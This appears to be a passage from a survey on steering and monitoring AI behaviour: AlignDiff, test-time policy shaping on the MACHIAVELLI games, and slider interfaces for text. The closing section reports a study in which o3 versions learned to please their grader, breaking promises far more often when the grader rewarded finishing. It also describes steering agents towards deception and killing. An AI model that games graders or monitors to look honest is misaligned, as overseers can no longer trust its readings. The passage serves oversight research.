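| From step | Speed target | Torso height target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 0.875 | 0.7 |
| 600 | 0.3875 | 0.35 |

The AlignDiff paper compares the walker's actual speed and height with the values that match the target scores in the recordings. It reports that AlignDiff followed the changing targets quickly and accurately, while the other methods changed speed and height in the right direction but missed the target values. The measurements came from the simulator, not the attribute model.

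The results are plotted as curves, without numbers for the delay or the remaining error. AlignDiff's slow planning is also a problem here, because the 200 steps between two changes take nearly a minute to compute. That is much too slow for an owner who wants to quieten a real robot before it wakes a child. A higher guidance weight would speed up the switch in an emergency, but it would also raise the risk of unworkable plans.

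Turning a control all the way down may not stop the robot. On AlignDiff's scale, a speed of 0 means the slowest movement in the recordings, so a robot with such a control still needs a separate stop button.

Working out numbers for the attributes also takes time, so Dong and colleagues let users type instructions instead. A program finds the stored sentence closest in meaning to the instruction and adjusts the attributes to match. This is convenient for common requests, but an instruction unlike any stored sentence could cause the wrong change.

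### Steering a trained agent away from harm

Speed and height are matters of style, but people who oversee agents often worry about harm. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used attribute classifiers to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. Their method, test-time policy shaping, changes how an agent chooses its actions without retraining the agent.

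Mujtaba and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. Labels show which actions involve deception, killing, stealing and other violations, and which give the agent more power, for example through money or social influence. They trained one agent per game to earn as many points as possible. They also trained a classifier for each attribute on a separate set of games, so that the classifiers could score actions in games they weren't trained on.

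When the agent has to act, its policy gives each action a a probability P_agent(a). The classifier gives the action a score C(a), which is higher if the action is more likely to show the attribute. The program turns these scores into a second set of probabilities:

P_attribute(a) = softmax(s · C(a)),

where softmax makes the values positive and scales them to add up to 1. The sign s is −1 to avoid the attribute and +1 to seek it. For several attributes, the program averages their probabilities. It then mixes the two sets with a weight α between 0 and 1:

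π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_attribute(a).

Suppose an agent can kill a guard or sneak past, and its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The classifier for killing scores the actions 2 and −1. With s = −1, the scores become −2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. At α = 0.5, the probability of killing the guard falls from 0.8 to about 0.42, and at α = 1 it falls to 0.05.

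The method scores every action before the agent takes it, so an overseer doesn't have to react in time. But α is a preference weight, so an overseer can't use it to request a particular level of deception. It also can't forbid an action. At α = 0.5, every action keeps at least half the probability the agent gave it, however harmful the classifier rates it.

### What the steering costs

Training an agent for each game takes hours, so Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten of the 134 games. Harm in the table is scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. Points are relative to the total available, and the random agent gets 12.0. The figures for single attributes come from agents steered away from that attribute alone, while the totals are averages over all these agents. The last column gives results for an older method that lowers the value of harmful actions during training.

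| Measure | Reward only | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 27.7 |
| Deception | 141.8 | 78.9 | 64.6 | 98.4 |
| Killing | 162.2 | 101.0 | 50.4 | 102.3 |
| Stealing | 134.4 | 93.3 | 71.4 | 104.9 |
| All violations | 162.1 | 100.1 | 94.7 | 105.7 |
| All power-seeking | 163.7 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 106.3 |

Steering clearly reduced harm, but the agents got much worse at the games. At α = 0.5, they kept only about a fifth of their lead over random play, and at α = 1 they kept none. Some of this loss is unavoidable because agents can't make progress in certain scenes without committing a violation.

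The comparison with the older method, which applies a penalty during training, suggests that much of the loss in points is avoidable. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that test-time shaping does better than training-time shaping, and it does reduce harm further for single attributes. For total violations, though, the training penalty gives a similar result with a far smaller loss of points. At α = 0.2, the steered agents earned 19.2 points with a violation score of 106.0, while the agents trained with a penalty earned 27.7 points with a violation score of 105.7. Test-time shaping is therefore most attractive when retraining is impossible or when someone wants to change the priorities later. Its lead over language-model agents is less informative, because those agents ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

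The averages are also uncertain because they come from only ten games. The unsteered agents' killing score averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190 across games, and the reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and economic power were not statistically significant.

Reducing one kind of harm affected others. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, so steering against one of them may reduce the rest. Deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest this is because the games often offer a milder violation, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. Someone who watches only the killing score would see an improvement and could miss the extra lies.

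Steering against two attributes at once also weakens the effect on each. The deception score was 78.9 when the program steered against deception alone, but 88.0 or 89.6 when it also steered against a form of harm.

The same classifiers would make poor alarms for a human overseer. On average, they catch about 90% of the actions that show an attribute, but they also flag many harmless ones. The published scores imply that only about one in nine actions flagged for killing involves a killing. A person who had to check every alarm would soon start to ignore them. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms because they make the agent more cautious.

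### Checking that a change took effect

After changing a setting, people need to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed. For the game agents, Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that draws each run as a path of scenes, coloured red where the agent committed a violation and green elsewhere. Pointing at a scene shows its text, the available actions and their attributes, so a user can see whether the agent had a harmless alternative. The viewer depends on the benchmark's labels, which don't exist for an agent outside a game.

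Developers can use a persona vector both to measure a trait and to suppress it by subtracting the vector from the activations, but the measurement can't easily show whether the suppression worked. In the earlier example, subtracting 1.4v from the activation (3, 2) lowers the reading from 3.6 to 2.2 by arithmetic alone, and the reading would drop just as far if the model's answer stayed the same. Scoring the answer itself would be a better check.

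For text, the interface in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* highlights the words that a setting affected. Users turn a phrase in their prompt, such as "enthusiastic", into a slider. At each word, the program compares the model's probabilities with and without that phrase and multiplies the difference by the slider's strength λ:

log p_λ(word) = log p_without(word) + λ · [log p_with(word) − log p_without(word)].

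Suppose "exciting" has a probability of 0.02 without the phrase and 0.06 with it. The phrase makes the word three times as likely, so λ = 2 makes it nine times as likely, or 0.18 before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

To choose the highlights, the program compares each word's probability under the current settings with its probability when that one slider is at zero. It marks the word green if the slider made it at least 10% more likely and red if the slider made it at least 10% less likely. The model wrote the red words even though the slider made them less likely.

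To test the highlights, the researchers kept a text fixed, moved one slider and recalculated the probability of every word. The highlights correctly predicted the direction of the change for 81.4% of the marked words. The figure was 83.2% with one slider in use and 80.8% with three. On the same test, the figure for unmarked words was 67.2%, so the highlights' advantage is only about 14 percentage points. Green highlights were right for 85.1% of words, but red ones for only 58.1%, which is below the figure for unmarked words.

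Some errors are to be expected, because a word can become more likely at a moderate setting and less likely at a higher one, as a stronger word replaces it. Raising the enthusiasm slider a little might make "nice" more likely, while raising it further might favor "amazing" instead. The test also didn't generate new text, so it shows how the slider changes the odds of the existing words but not what the next draft will look like.

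A slider can also fail altogether. On a seven-point scale, a model judge's rating of generosity fell by 0.08 points for each step up on the generosity slider, when it should have risen by about one. The warmth slider raised the warmth rating by only 0.25 points per step, compared with 0.40 when the number was written into the prompt. Readers may not notice a difference even when words are highlighted, as the earlier perception studies also suggest.

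### What users made of the sliders

Twelve people who use language models every day tried the slider interface and an ordinary chat window, both running the same model. They had to reproduce three versions of an email or an explanation, which differed in features such as tone and audience. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of four requirements with the sliders and 3.31 with chat alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of how changes affected the output at 6.25 with the sliders and 3.25 with chat.

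People's sense of understanding rose far more than their success. The tasks were fairly easy, which left little room for higher scores, but the gap is still a reason for caution because an overseer who feels in control may check less carefully. The study also compared the whole interface with chat, so the benefit could come from the sliders or the record of earlier versions rather than the highlights.

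In interviews, one participant described using the highlights to discover that two parts of a prompt conflicted, since stressing a paper's contributions made the text less accurate. An overseer would want to find this kind of problem. Three others wanted coarser highlights, and one of them judged tone from the whole text rather than from single words. Another had to push a slider to its maximum before the middle settings meant anything. Testing the maximum works for a draft email, but testing an agent's loudest walk at night would make the noise the user wants to avoid.

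### Tone settings in ChatGPT

In December 2025, OpenAI added graded tone settings to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and other features (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). Users choose More, Default or Less for each one. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, illustrates how each setting changes the answer to a request for job interview tips.

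ChatGPT's settings apply to the current chat and to new ones, but OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style". They also work alongside the user's chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories. If an answer is no warmer after a user selects More, any of these could be the reason. The user can check the effect by asking the same question before and after the change, but each setting has only three positions, which leaves little room for correcting it.

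### Who may turn a control up

A control that reduces a harmful attribute can usually increase it too. In test-time policy shaping, this takes only a change of sign. Mujtaba and colleagues took agents that had learned to avoid harm through a training penalty and steered them towards violations. At α = 0.8, the deception score rose from 98.4 to 162.1, higher than the 141.8 for agents trained purely for reward. The killing score rose from 102.3 to 163.0.

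They present this as an advantage, because training may have built in a value that turns out to be wrong or doesn't fit a new situation. In the SteerLM paper, Dong and colleagues likewise defend a toxicity setting that can go up as well as down, because game designers may want a rude character and safety testers may need toxic text. To limit abuse, Dong and colleagues suggest withholding some of the controls from users who can't show an acceptable use for them.

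Such a restriction can work when a company runs the model itself. The company could also let users lower a harmful attribute but not raise it. Neither measure helps once people can download the model and run it themselves. NVIDIA released a version of SteerLM for download, and anyone who runs it can write any toxicity value into the prompt.

Restricting access can also make oversight harder. A hospital may have good reason to make a model more cautious than its developer did, but its staff can't do that if only the developer can use the controls. Dong and colleagues generally prefer to give developers explicit control over a model's values instead of fixing those values for them. That leaves open how much control developers should pass on to their own users.

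### Attributes that nobody named

Attribute scores show an overseer only the attributes that are measured. MACHIAVELLI defines thirteen kinds of ethical violation, but Mujtaba and colleagues used only the ten most frequent, leaving out broken promises, vandalism and a category for other wrongdoing. Their agents could break promises without changing any score, even though a rare violation can be more serious than a common one. This gap matters more because steering has side effects.

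One answer is to make the list easy to extend. Lambert notes that a program can find a persona vector from only a verbal description of the trait. *Nautilus Compass* offers a drift detector for closed models, whose activations users can't read, and lets users write the detector's reference points. Both approaches let people start watching for a problem sooner, but only after someone has thought of it.

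A more general measure might catch problems that nobody listed in advance. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes measuring how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. A large shift could prompt a person to look more closely. But a model can do harm without leaving that persona, and using the paper's method for limiting this drift in real products remains an open problem.

### Policies that learn to please the scorer

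A good reading is reassuring only if the policy has not learned to produce good readings without the attribute they are meant to measure. Image generators can already hit a scorer's target without visibly changing the picture. A language model could go further, because it can learn what its scorer rewards and adjust its behavior to match.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's output) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task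 that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. An observer who saw only the version that broke its promise 9% of the time would have thought the model fairly honest. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor of a deployed model as a grader. A visible honesty gauge may therefore make a model that has learned to satisfy graders look honest without making it honest when the gauge is off.

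The experiment didn't involve attribute controls, and the risk depends on how developers build them. Mujtaba and colleagues' agents trained only on game points, so they could not learn to exploit the attribute classifiers. AlignDiff and the original SteerLM learn by imitating labelled examples, so they are less likely to exploit a scorer than models trained on its rewards. They can still learn the scorer's mistakes from the labels.

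The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove the habit, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will earn full reward in the new cases too.

Developers can instead keep a separate scorer that they never use in training, or read the activations as well as the output. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses activations partly because a model that behaves differently under evaluation may change its answers more easily than its internal state. This protection lasts only while developers keep the readings out of training, because rewarding a model for a low reading turns the reading into another grader.
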